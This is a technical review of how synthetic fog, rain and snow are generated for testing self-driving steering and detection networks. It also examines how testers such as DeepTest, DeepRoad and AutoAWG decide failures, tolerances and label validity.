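A clear street could look many different ways in snow, but a one-to-one translator produces only one of them. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced MUNIT, which can produce many. It encodes each image as a content code, which holds what clear and snowy pictures have in common, and a style code, which holds what is specific to one kind. To translate a clear photograph, the program replaces its style code with a snow style and decodes the result into an image. The tester can draw the snow style at random, repeating the draw for other versions, or take it from an example photograph.

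The tester can thus make many snowy pictures from one seed image, and the testing tool TACTIC searches for the style codes that cause the most errors. Style codes give the tester real control over the weather, but they don't specify visibility or snow depth in physical units. A photograph of a blizzard should produce heavier weather than one of a light dusting, but nobody has measured how much heavier.

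The usefulness of these images for testing depends heavily on how the model separates content from style. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) explicitly assumes that the content code carries the label and the style code carries only the nuisance variation. However, MUNIT has no access to labels, and *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) says its major drawback is that it defines content vaguely, as whatever the two sets of pictures share. If the streets in the snowy set are emptier than those in the clear set, emptiness can become part of the snow style, and the translator may then remove traffic as it adds snow.

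### Editing with diffusion models

A text description can guide each step of noise removal in a diffusion model. Testers can apply such a model to a seed image in three main ways.

The simplest way to add weather to a photograph with an image generator is to ask for it in a written instruction. One type of editor adds a set amount of noise to the photograph, then removes it while following the text. More noise allows larger changes to the weather but preserves less of the scene. Tijink and colleagues tried this on Cityscapes images using the model SDXL at a noise strength of 0.5, asking for realistic falling rain and wet, reflective surfaces. The edited images lost detail, and objects were smoothed over. Google's Nano Banana, which edits a picture directly from an instruction, made more convincing rain but in some cases removed moving objects. The researchers found it hard to control the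 rain's intensity or direction with either model.

In inpainting, the tester draws a mask and the model repaints only the pixels inside it. If the mask covers the road surface, the model can add snow there while leaving the cars and pedestrians outside the mask exactly as the camera recorded them, but it also repaints any lane markings under the mask. The mask determines where the weather appears but not how thick it is. Inpainting is poorly suited to fog because fog alters almost every pixel.

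Structural control gives the model a map of the scene in addition to the text. *FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supplies a road map, three-dimensional boxes around the vehicles and a depth map, which a second network, ControlNet, uses to guide image generation. It builds new scenes from these layouts instead of editing photographs, so a car appears in the position set by its box but looks like a different car. FrozenDrive leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged to preserve what the model already knows about snow. Developers usually retrain these models on driving footage, most of which contains no snow, and the retrained models lose much of that knowledge and struggle to produce a plausible snowy street. Rare objects also come out worse than common ones. In the nuScenes driving dataset, bicycles appear only about 2.3% as often as cars, which is a problem for testing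 whether a detector misses cyclists.

### Video translators and the trade-off between weather and scene

Translators published in 2026 work on video, so that the snow in one frame matches the snow in the next. In *AutoAWG*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare their method to a colouring book. They extract three drawings from the original video: a depth map, a rough sketch and a fine line drawing. A diffusion model then colours them in with the requested weather. The drawings differ in how tightly they constrain the result. To measure the effect, the researchers translated clips into fog, rain, snow and night. They used one network to check whether each frame showed the requested condition and an object detector to check how well the translation had preserved the traffic.

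| Guidance given to the model | Frames that show the requested condition | Detector score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth map only | 100% | 0.52 |
| Rough sketch only | 100% | 0.53 |
| Fine line drawing only | 56% | 0.65 |
| All three, over the whole picture | 54% | 0.67 |
| AutoAWG | 95% | 0.66 |

Loose guidance always produces the requested weather but renders the traffic less accurately. Tight guidance preserves the traffic, but nearly half the frames don't show the requested weather, because a line drawing detailed enough to include tree bark leaves little room to add snow. AutoAWG largely preserves the traffic and still produces the weather by applying the fine drawing only to people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs, and leaving the sky unconstrained. Only the sketch and the depth map constrain lane markings, so the method is better suited to testing object detectors than steering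 networks.

The detector score is also a flawed measure of preservation because it falls both when the generator erases a car and when realistic fog hides one. A generator tuned to keep the score high may paint the weather around pedestrians instead of over them, and AutoAWG's training gives extra weight to these regions. When Hu and colleagues translated nuScenes footage and kept the original labels, a three-dimensional detector scored 0.338, against 0.355 on the untouched footage. They count this small drop as a success, which is reasonable for training data, but a tester looking for failures in bad weather might question whether the generated weather was severe enough.

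For fog and snow, Hu and colleagues had only still photographs from ACDC, so they turned each one into a 45-frame clip by zooming in towards the vanishing point of the road. The snow in these clips does not move correctly, because the flakes hang in the air and grow instead of falling. Long videos also drift, because AutoAWG generates them in segments and starts each segment from the last frame of the previous one. Over 150 frames, its FID worsened by 8.4 points, compared with 19.2 and 28.1 for two older models.

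*RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a driving world model, a video generator trained to predict how a road scene continues. The model receives the original video as well as drawings of it, which helps it keep the colours of cars and the texture of the road. To get training pairs, the researchers took real footage of bad weather and used other generators to make a fake clear version. They then trained the model to turn the fake clear video into the real bad-weather one, so it learned weather from real recordings, including spray from tyres and the sweep of wipers. At first it mishandled real sunshine, which the fake clear videos lacked, and sometimes turned glare into unnatural precipitation. Further training on more realistic clear videos, which the model itself produced, reduced the problem.

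The researchers also trained the model to preserve the scene. A segmentation program outlined lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles before and after translation, and the model received a reward when the outlines overlapped. The average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the remaining mismatch may be legitimate, since snow does cover lane markings. For that reason, the researchers requested no weather during this stage, so the reward never directly checked a scene in heavy snow.

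The comparison used 100 clear videos, each translated into fog, rain and snow. Structural change measured how far the layout departed from the original, and a vision-language model graded realism from 1 to 5.

| Translator | How it works | Structural change | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-VACE | General video editor | 0.01 | 2.24 |
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | Guided by scene geometry | 0.02 | 4.16 |
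| AutoAWG | Guided by three drawings | 0.03 | 4.82 |
| IntrinsicWeather | Learned from simulator images | 0.04 | 4.68 |
| RealWeather | World model given the original video | 0.04 | 4.99 |
| WeatherEdit | Weather added to a 3D reconstruction | 0.07 | 3.63 |

Wan2.1-VACE preserves the scene best mainly because it adds so little weather. A program that returned its input unchanged would have a structural change of zero, so a preservation score is meaningful only alongside a weather score. The trade-off between preserving the scene and adding realistic weather is not strict, since WeatherEdit changes the layout most and its output still looks less real than that of four of the others.

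The realism grades should be treated with some caution. RealWeather's 4.99 is almost the maximum, and it was assigned by a neural network. Tijink and colleagues had 77 people and the model Gemini rank four kinds of synthetic rain. The people put one method clearly first, but Gemini ranked a different one highest. FID can also mislead. The same team compared synthetic rain with the real rain in ACDC and got an average FID of 201 for a physics-based method that draws streaks and 123 for their own method. Clear Cityscapes photographs with no rain scored better than both, at 118. FID is affected by differences in cameras and streets as well as weather. Hu and colleagues report an FID of 12.5 for AutoAWG, but they obtained it by translating each video into the weather it already had.

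The severity of the weather these translators produce depends mostly on how the request is worded. RealWeather can produce dense snowfall with puddles when asked. Ning and colleagues show examples of weaker and stronger weather, but they list the lack of precise weather control as a limitation. Neither method produces a series of images at set visibilities, such as 300, 150 and 50 m, for a tester to use.

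### Wet roads without a trained weather generator

*Rain Beyond Streaks*, from the same year, returns to formulas and uses trained networks only to supply the depth map and the outline of the ground. Tijink and colleagues' program, CascadeRS, flips the part of the picture above the horizon, blurs it and blends it into the road as a reflection. It then adds puddles shaped by random noise, confines them to the ground, and lays fog and ten depth-sorted layers of rain streaks on top. A single setting from 0 to 100 controls the strength of all these effects.

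Viewers ranked CascadeRS's images above those of TPSeNCE and two older formula-based programs. Reflections hurt segmentation networks more than rain streaks did, which supports the suspicion that tests are too easy when they add rain but leave the road dry. CascadeRS adds its effects on top of the original photograph, so it can't move a lane edge or add a car that wasn't there, but an error in the ground outline would put a puddle in the wrong place. CascadeRS doesn't add drops to the lens, and its rain intensity control is not calibrated in millimetres per hour.

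## How a wrong output is declared

After a steering network produces an angle for the altered picture, the tester needs a rule for deciding whether that angle passes or fails. Requiring exactly the same angle as for the clear picture is useless. The network computes the angle from every pixel, and fog changes nearly every pixel, so the angle almost always moves a little. If the network returns 7.00° left for the clear picture and 7.02° left for the foggy one, the tester would have to record a failure, just as for a swing to 5° right. Zhang and colleagues call the requirement "too strong to be practical", because a slightly different angle can be just as safe.

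### DeepTest's relaxed rule

Tian and colleagues base the tolerance on the errors that the network makes anyway. They run it on the unaltered images, square the difference between each output and the human driver's angle, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, or MSE. An altered image passes if

(label − output on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

The tester chooses λ. A low value produces false alarms, and a high value lets real errors through.

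Because the rule compares outputs with labels, an unaltered image can fail it too. If a network's errors followed a bell curve, about 32% of unaltered images would fail at λ = 1, 2.5% at λ = 5 and 0.2% at λ = 10. Tian and colleagues don't report how many unaltered images fail, so their weather counts include an unknown number of errors that the network would have made without the synthetic weather.

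The rule also allows larger deviations for a less accurate network, since a larger MSE widens the tolerance. This matters when comparing networks, as the figures in degrees show.

### The tolerance in degrees

For the Udacity network Chauffeur, Tian and colleagues list an MSE of 0.06. They explain that the car steers at most 25° to either side and that they divide angles by 25, so outputs should lie between −1 and 1. If these figures are taken literally, the tolerance is 25° × √(λ × 0.06). Because of the square root, raising λ tenfold only roughly triples the tolerance.

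However, the label "MSE" may be wrong. If 0.06 is the square root of the MSE, the tolerance is 0.06 × √λ in the same units. The units are also uncertain. *AutoMT* (2025), a newer testing framework, combines Udacity's recordings with another dataset and uses steering labels in radians.

| Meaning of 0.06 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, angles divided by 25° (as published) | 6.1° | 13.7° | 19.4° |
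| Root error, angles divided by 25° | 1.5° | 3.4° | 4.7° |
| Root error in radians | 3.4° | 7.7° | 10.9° |

If the squared error were computed in radians, the tolerance for λ = 10 would be 44°, which is hard to reconcile with a car that steers at most 25° either way.

The altered images that broke the rule had an average squared error of 0.41, which also fits the published meaning. If each of them had to exceed 5 × 0.06 = 0.30, an average a little above that is about right, although Tian and colleagues don't state the λ behind this figure. But the size of the steering error is evidence against that meaning. A car with 2.8 m between its axles and its front wheels turned by 6.1° drives in a circle of about 26 m radius, roughly as it would around a street corner. A third-place finish in a steering competition would be surprising for a network that was typically this far off, so a typical error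 of 1.5° is more plausible.

The angles given below for DeepTest follow its published formula. They could be about four times too large, but the paper does not make clear whether they are.

Each network also has its own tolerance. At λ = 5, Rambo (MSE 0.05) may deviate by up to 12.5°, Chauffeur by up to 13.7° and Epoch (MSE 0.10) by up to 17.7°. An output that is 15° off therefore counts as a failure for Rambo and Chauffeur but not for Epoch.

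### DeepTest's failure counts

Tian and colleagues tested these three networks, which had placed second, third and sixth in Udacity's 2016 competition. The table shows the total failures across all three.

| λ | Tolerance for Chauffeur | Fog failures | Rain failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 2 | 8.7° | 6,503 | 2,650 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 2,801 | 63 |

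The text of the paper swaps the two counts for λ = 5, giving 4,448 for rain and 741 for fog. The paper's tables agree with each other, and the counts for the three networks add up to the totals above.

Raising λ from 5 to 10 removes 91% of the rain failures but only 37% of the fog failures, so most rain failures were fairly close to the λ = 5 limit, while many fog failures were far beyond it.

| Network | Input | Fog failures | Rain failures |
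|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | Features of the previous 100 frames | 201 | 650 |
| Epoch | One frame | 135 | 64 |
| Rambo | Differences among three frames | 4,112 | 27 |

Rambo accounts for 92% of the fog failures and Chauffeur for 88% of the rain failures. Without Rambo, there are more failures in rain (714) than in fog (336), so the totals can't show that fog is harder for steering networks than rain. Even at λ = 10, Rambo accounts for at least 2,465 of the 2,801 fog failures, because the other two networks had only 336 at λ = 5 and a looser rule cannot add failures.

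For simple changes such as rotation, Tian and colleagues counted failures only at settings where the MSE stayed within a margin of its value on the original images, because a large rise may mean that the right answer has changed. A road picture rotated by 30°, for example, no longer has an obvious steering angle. But this filter can hide a real weakness, since the MSE also rises when a network handles a change badly on most images.

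They exempted fog and rain from the filter because neither should affect steering. Fog would not have passed for Epoch, since it raised the MSE from 0.10 to 0.18 and the widest margin they tried was 0.05. Rain, which raised it to 0.13, would have passed at a margin of 0.03. The largest category of failures therefore rests on an assumption that the team's own filter would not have supported for at least one network.

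### False alarms and retraining

Tian and colleagues then checked the reported failures by hand and agreed that 130 were false positives, in which the network's output was safe. That is 2% of the 6,339 failures at λ = 5, a total that includes simple changes and combinations of changes as well as fog and rain. Fog produced 34 false positives and rain 23. The rate varied widely between networks. In rain, 11 of Rambo's 27 failures were false positives, but none of Epoch's 64 were.

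The researchers call this check subjective and approximate. It was based on whether the steering angle looked safe in a still picture, so it would not catch a failure caused by fog that no camera could record. It also covered only reported failures, so it does not show how many unsafe outputs passed.

The team also retrained Epoch on its original training data plus a random 66% of the synthetic images, then tested it on the other 34% and on their unaltered versions.

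| Epoch's MSE | Unaltered images | Foggy images | Rainy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| After retraining | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The paper's headline gain of 46% is the fall in squared error in rain. The typical error falls by 27%, from 9.0° to 6.6°.

The split between training and test images probably makes these gains look better than they are. All the synthetic images come from one recording, in which neighbouring frames are a twentieth of a second apart and nearly identical. With a random split, about 88% of the test images would have the frame just before or after them in the training set, with the same weather added. Epoch may therefore have learned both this stretch of road and the look of the filters. After retraining, it steered better in synthetic rain than in sunshine, which may be a sign of this. A fairer test would use a different road.

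### Comparing with the network's own earlier output

Zhang and colleagues' rule uses only the change in the network's output and needs no label, so a tester can apply it to any road video, even one without recorded steering angles.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose the road is straight, the tolerance is 10° and the network wrongly steers 14° right in clear weather. If it steers 13° right in fog, its output has changed by only 1°, so it passes the comparison with its earlier output but fails the comparison with the label. If it steers 1° right in fog, which is nearly correct, it passes the comparison with the label but fails the other because its output has changed by 13°. Comparing outputs measures only how sensitive the network is to weather. A tester who has labels can also measure its accuracy in that weather, and so separate the errors that the weather caused from those that were already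 there.

Zhang and colleagues tested Chauffeur and two other Udacity networks, Autumn and Rwightman, on snow and rain generated with the image translator UNIT.

| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
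| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The researchers conclude that Rwightman is the most stable of the three, and this holds at every tolerance. Other conclusions depend on the tolerance. Rwightman has about twice as many inconsistencies in rain as in snow at 10°, but more in snow at 20° and above. In rain, it has only slightly fewer inconsistencies than Chauffeur at 10°, but about half as many at 20°.

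DeepTest derived its tolerance from the network's average error, and DeepRoad used round numbers, all of them large. Neither team based its choice on how much steering error a car can safely make. If the 10° tolerance refers to the front wheels, an error of that size would put the car from the earlier example into a circle of about 16 m radius, which no car could follow at motorway speed. Both teams published counts at several tolerances, so readers can at least see which findings depend on the choice.

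A failure also matters less if the system would have handed control back to the driver. DeepRoad includes a second tool for rejecting camera images that differ too much from the training images. In a trial on real photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that one possible threshold would reject all the rainy images and 85% of the snowy ones, so a car with this check would stop driving itself in most of the weather used for the steering test. The same threshold would also reject 21% of sunny images, which is too many for a usable product.

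### Two networks that react to motion

Autumn's rain count is strange because it stays the same as the tolerance rises. Every rainy frame changed the model's output by either 10° or less or more than 40°. An ordinarily fragile model should show changes of all sizes, as Chauffeur did. Zhang and colleagues don't specify how many rainy frames they tested. The 5,279 failures would be 94% of the frames if they used only the shorter of their two recordings, or 25% if they used both.

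The size of the changes is just as odd. If both teams measured the same angle, the car can steer at most 25° to either side. A change of more than 40° then requires either hard steering in opposite directions in sunshine and rain, or an output beyond that limit. The recordings show highway driving, where hard steering is rare, so an output beyond the limit is more likely. This looks more like a processing failure than a misjudged bend.

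Autumn steers using optical flow, its estimate of the motion between frames. UNIT translates each frame separately, and flicker between the translated frames would disrupt that estimate. False movement in the texture of a wet road could give Autumn's steering component input far outside its training data.

Frame-by-frame translation explains the pattern better than Autumn's lack of memory, which Zhang and colleagues suggested. Epoch, which reads single frames and also has no memory, had few failures in DeepTest's fog and rain, although it was tested on different images and under a looser rule. A lack of memory also wouldn't explain why no change fell between 10° and 40°. Frame-by-frame translation is still an inference, and a fault in the test software, such as feeding frames in the wrong order, could produce the same pattern.

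Rambo's 4,112 fog failures look similar at first, because its input is the differences between frames. Suppose a pixel's value is 100 in one frame and 110 in the next. A fog filter that keeps 40% of the contrast and adds the same grey to both frames shrinks the difference from 10 to 4. If the filter instead draws a new fog pattern for each frame, and the second pattern is 20 units brighter at that pixel, the difference becomes 24, of which 20 is false motion.

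Tian and colleagues don't specify whether their fog pattern stayed the same from frame to frame, but Rambo's other results suggest that it did. Rambo had the fewest rain failures of the three networks. Rain streaks redrawn for every frame would have filled its difference images with lines, while identical streaks would largely cancel out. Added brightness also cancels out, and Rambo had 15 brightness failures, compared with 32 for Epoch and 97 for Chauffeur.

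The more likely explanation is therefore that fog weakened the differences that Rambo steers by. Real fog would also weaken them, so some of the failures may reflect a genuine weakness. But nearby objects move furthest across the picture and contribute much of the difference signal, and a filter that ignores distance fades them far more than real fog would. The count of 4,112 failures probably overstates the problem even if the editing caused no flicker.

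A simple control could test both explanations. The tester would add one fixed weather pattern to a whole clip, then repeat the test with a new pattern on every frame. If failures rose sharply in the second run, the flicker would be the cause. Neither team reports such a control.

### Varying the density and direction of fog

A metamorphic relation can also link two foggy pictures. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a relation from Pan and colleagues for steering networks, which requires that neither the density nor the direction of the fog affect the steering angle. Written out,

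N(x with fog of density d₁ and direction r₁) ≈ N(x with fog of density d₂ and direction r₂)

where N is the network and x the seed image. The fog law uses one density for the whole scene, so it has no direction. Testing that half of the relation requires fog that varies across the picture or drifts.

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) distinguishes between a relation stated in words and the exact changes a tester derives from it. For example, "make the fog denser" is one relation, but cutting visibility from 300 m to 150 m and cutting it to 50 m are different tests. A tester needs a series of such tests to see at what visibility the steering starts to drift.

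Comparing only neighbouring pictures in such a series can miss a large total change. Suppose the network steers 2° left at 300 m, 4° right at 150 m and 10° right at 50 m. With a tolerance of 10°, both neighbouring pairs pass because each differs by 6°, although the angle has changed by 12° in all. Comparing every version with the same reference picture avoids this. The relation also can't hold at every density, because dense enough fog hides the road that the network is supposed to follow.

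### Rules for object detectors and segmentation networks

An object detector returns a list of boxes, so the rule for declaring an error has to determine whether two boxes mark the same object. The *Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* describes a relation by Shao and colleagues under which every object detected in the original image should also be detected in the synthetic one. Applying this relation requires another tolerance, for how closely two boxes must overlap. A common measure divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and a score above 0.5 counts as a match. If a pedestrian's box 40 pixels wide shifts sideways by 10 pixels, it scores 0.6 and matches. If it shifts by 15 pixels, it scores 0.45, and the tester records a lost pedestrian even though the detector still found one.

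This relation catches objects that disappear in the rain but not false detections that appear there, such as a car seen in a reflection. It also treats the detector's output on the clear image as correct, so it never tests for a pedestrian missed in that image, and it counts a failure when a false detection vanishes in fog. Using labels avoids both problems, provided that the weather has not hidden the object.

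Other relations compare outputs over time. In one, which the survey attributes to Ramanagopal and colleagues, an object detected in one frame should also be detected in a later frame. Synthetic weather that flickers could break this relation even if the detector handles steady rain well. Some relations require the output to change. For example, when a traffic light changes colour, the recognised colour should change with it.

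Such rules have also exposed inconsistencies in software other than competition entries. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) changed the brightness in particular regions of driving scenes and found that the camera software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform, detected obstacles inconsistently.

For segmentation, the survey describes only checks against labels, including road labels that a program derives from laser-scanner readings. These checks usually produce a score for overlap with the label, averaged over many images, rather than a pass or fail for each image. Averaging removes the need to choose a tolerance, but it can hide a dangerous error. If the segmentation misses a pedestrian who fills 0.5% of the image, 99.5% of the pixels can still be correct. To catch such errors, a tester has to score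 pedestrians separately or set a limit for that class.

More recent rules rely less on a single frame. *AutoMT* extracts relations from traffic rules and takes the median of a network's outputs over the frames of a test, so one stray steering angle doesn't decide the result. Some of its relations require a change, such as steering to the left within a given range. *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) checks sequences and groups of relations over several inputs. A median would remove many of the isolated errors that DeepTest and DeepRoad counted, but a network that is wrong in most frames, as Autumn may have been in rain, would still fail.

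## When the weather changes the right answer

Every failure count so far depends on the recorded answer still being right after weather is added to the image. The answer can become wrong if the weather hides the labelled object, the image generator changes the scene, or the conditions call for different driving. A tester who doesn't separate these cases may blame a network for missing something that no camera could record, or pass one that drives much too fast for the fog.

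### Objects that the weather hides

Suppose a tester adds fog with a visibility of 50 m to a photograph of a pedestrian 60 m away. In the fog law, this visibility corresponds to a β of about 0.06 per metre, so the share of contrast that survives at 60 m is

t = exp(−0.06 × 60) = 0.027

If the pedestrian's coat has a pixel value of 40, the wall behind it 80 and the fog 200, the coat becomes 196 and the wall 197 in the foggy image. The pedestrian now differs from the wall by one brightness level. The annotation is still "pedestrian", so the test counts a missing box as a failure.

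There is a good case for counting an undetected pedestrian as a miss even when fog hides them, because the car may hit them. If testers dropped hidden people from the labels, scores could improve as the fog thickened, until no labelled people remained.

The argument against penalizing the detector for missing a pedestrian hidden by synthetic fog is that the network cannot use light that never reached the camera, so we learn nothing about the network from the miss. Retraining on such images won't help, and may teach the detector to guess from context, for example that there is a pedestrian near every crossing. A real camera would do even worse than the synthetic image suggests, because its electronic noise stays the same in fog, whereas the fog formula fades the noise in the original photograph along with everything else.

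Both arguments hold, but they concern different faults. Driving faster than the camera can support is a fault of the car, not of the detector. When comparing detectors, it makes sense to leave out people beyond the visibility limit and report them separately. A tester who adds fog by formula can do this easily, because the program has already calculated t for every pixel.

The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, though. Some definitions of visibility use 2% of contrast instead of 5%, which would put the limit in this fog at 65 m and make the pedestrian count as visible. A grey coat against a grey wall also disappears sooner than a black coat would. Image generators provide no value of t for the weather they produce.

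### Limits based on what people can recognise

Another way to set the limit is to test what people can still see. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect a network's either. They rated each change from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (none of the original's visual information remains). About 2,000 people saw pictures for 0.2 seconds each and said whether they showed a car. The researchers then looked for the point on the scale at which people began to do significantly worse than on the originals.

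When artificial frost was added to photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, people's accuracy held up to a severity of 0.84. A network's accuracy must not fall at all up to that limit. A separate limit applies when the tester has no labels and only checks that the answer stays the same. For changes in contrast, the closest of the eight tested changes to a flat fog filter, the limit was 0.77 for accuracy but only 0.28 for consistency. A fair severity therefore depends on whether the test compares outputs with the label, as DeepTest does, or with the network's earlier output, as DeepRoad does.

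None of the 13 networks met the requirements with 95% confidence. Those trained on ImageNet came within one percentage point, but the task was an easy yes-or-no one. In frost, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell from 99.6% to 99.1%. The severity levels in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark also don't match the limits. Its brightness images go past the point where people start to fail, while its frost images stop short of it and so leave out some fair tests.

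These limits can't yet be applied to synthetic weather. The eight changes include frost but not fog, rain or snow, and limits from one image collection don't apply to another. For the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, for example, the frost limit was 0.61. A single score for the whole picture also works poorly for fog. With 50 m visibility, a pedestrian 10 m away keeps 55% of their contrast, while one at 60 m keeps under 3%. Rejecting the picture would lose a fair test of the near pedestrian, but accepting it would include one who is barely visible. The limits are probably also too strict, because they are based on a 0.2-second glance and a driver watches the road for longer.

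Some of the same researchers later dropped the cut-off. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared networks with people at every severity, using 14 kinds of change and 7,718 participants. No network fully matched people across the whole range. With this approach, a miss counts against a network only to the extent that people do better, which would determine whether to penalise a network for missing the pedestrian at 60 m. But frost was again the only weather effect. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) covered fog and snow in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, but they set the top severity by eye, just before the scene became unreadable.

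### Scenes that the generator changes

A label marking a pedestrian's position is still correct when fog hides the pedestrian, but an image generator can remove the pedestrian altogether, which makes the label wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that trees or cars may be missing from DeepRoad's images and that this may undermine the test, but they don't report how often objects are missing.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often generated images lose their label, using digits and everyday objects instead of roads. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the task, even if the image looks unrealistic or the label differs from the original. They ran five generators that search for images a network gets wrong. In one experiment, which used photographs of house numbers,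 the expected label was always the digit 5. Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded the roughly quarter to a third on which the two disagreed. SelfOracle, in the table, is a program that checks validity automatically.

| Generator | Method | Accepted by SelfOracle | Valid according to people | Valid images that still showed a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Alters pixels | 99% | 77% | 79% |
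| DLFuzz | Alters pixels | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Generative model | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Generative model | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | Redraws outlines | 1% | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad produced convincing house numbers, but nearly all of them had turned into a different digit. The test still expected the network to answer 5, so it recorded an error even though the network was usually right to give another answer. Pictures of pizza kept their label much more often, in 83% to 100% of valid images, but there were only 20 images per generator. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) has since used human judges to check whether images from newer generative models are valid and keep their labels.

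These rates are too pessimistic for ordinary weather tests, because the generators kept only images that the network got wrong, and those are especially likely to include images whose correct label has changed. A milder form of the same effect appears whenever a tester counts failures. Suppose a weather generator makes the label wrong in 20 of 1,000 images and the network fails on all 20. If the network also fails on 3% of the other 980, that adds about 29 real errors. About 41% of the reported failures are then false alarms, even though 98% of the labels are correct.

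### Automatic checks on altered images

SelfOracle treats unfamiliar images as invalid. It trains a network to compress and redraw the classifier's training images, then rejects any image that the network redraws badly. SelfOracle and a similar program matched people's judgements in 78% of cases. Both accepted all of Sinvad's pizza pictures, although people considered only 60% of them valid. SelfOracle also rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers because they were black and white, but people could still read most of them. A program trained on sunny roads could likewise reject snow because it is unfamiliar. SelfOracle also doesn't compare an altered image with the original, so it can't detect that a 5 has become a 1.

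DeepRoad's input check also measures familiarity, but Zhang and colleagues designed it for use in the car. VGGNet, a pretrained image network, converts each image into a long list of numbers describing its content and texture, and a statistical method reduces the list to three numbers. The program then averages the distances from a camera image to the 100 nearest of 600 training images. If the average exceeds a threshold, the car does not use that image for steering. At the threshold mentioned earlier, the check rejects all the rainy images and most of the snowy ones, but also about a fifth of the sunny ones.

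Part of that separation may come from differences between cameras, because the sunny images are from the same Udacity dataset as the training images, while the rain and snow images are from YouTube. Using the check to filter test images would defeat the purpose, because it would discard most of the bad-weather images and keep a sunny image from which a car had vanished. The check makes more sense in the car, where handing control back to the driver is a reasonable response to thick fog.

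A more direct way to check the label is to compare the altered image with the original. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed the weather, season or location in simulator images. A segmentation network outlined the road before and after the change, and a program rejected the new image if the two outlines scored below 0.9 out of 1 for similarity. The researchers showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the program had accepted, and asked whether the road was the same. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

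| | Same road, according to people | Different road, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Program rejected | 16 | 20 |

Of the 51 images the program accepted, 3 (6%) showed a different road. Baresi and colleagues report this as 3% because they divide by all 87 pairs, but testers use only the accepted images. The program also rejected a quarter of the good images in this sample. This wastes little more than computing time, unless the rejected images are mostly those with the worst weather, where the segmentation network itself may fail to detect the road.

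The researchers chose the threshold by comparing straight roads, left turns and right turns, so the program may miss a gentle left-hand bend that has become a sharp one. It also checks only the road. The outline comparison that Ning and colleagues use covers pedestrians and vehicles too, but in bad weather it can't distinguish a pedestrian who has been erased from one who is hidden.

An edit can also leave out the change the tester asked for. *AutoMT* uses a vision-language model to look for the requested change, which may be weather, a pedestrian or a road sign. The model found the change in only 46% of the images based on German recordings and 50% of those from California. If the weather is missing, a steering test becomes too easy to pass because the picture has hardly changed, while a test that expects the car to slow down would report a false alarm.

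### Driving responses that should change

Even perfectly rendered fog can make the recorded answer wrong. A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) covers 25 m during a reaction time of 1 s. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 25² / (2 × 6) = 52 m, so the car needs about 77 m to stop. If visibility is 50 m and a stationary obstacle appears at that distance, the car hits it at 18 m/s (65 km/h). To stop in time, the car must be travelling at no more than about 19 m/s when the obstacle appears.

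On a straight road, the correct steering angle stays the same when a car slows down for fog. A metamorphic relation that requires the same steering in fog as in clear weather can therefore hold even though the correct speed changes. If the relation required the same speed instead, a network that slowed down sensibly would fail the test, while one that continued at 25 m/s would pass.

In *RMT*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) argue that testers need relations based on inequalities, because equality cannot express a rule such as slowing down by a certain ratio. In the example, the speed in fog should be at most 0.77 times the original speed, but that ratio is right only for a car that starts at 25 m/s. A car already travelling at 10 m/s can stop in 18 m and does not need to slow down. An expert who reviewed the relations in *AutoMT* raised the same objection to a rule that a car should slow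 down at a speed-limit sign, since the car may already be below the limit.

Some newer test methods treat speed separately from steering. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires the car to slow down when sunshine changes to rain. Its relations that require steering to stay the same cover changes to vehicles and obstacles, such as their size, but not changes in weather.

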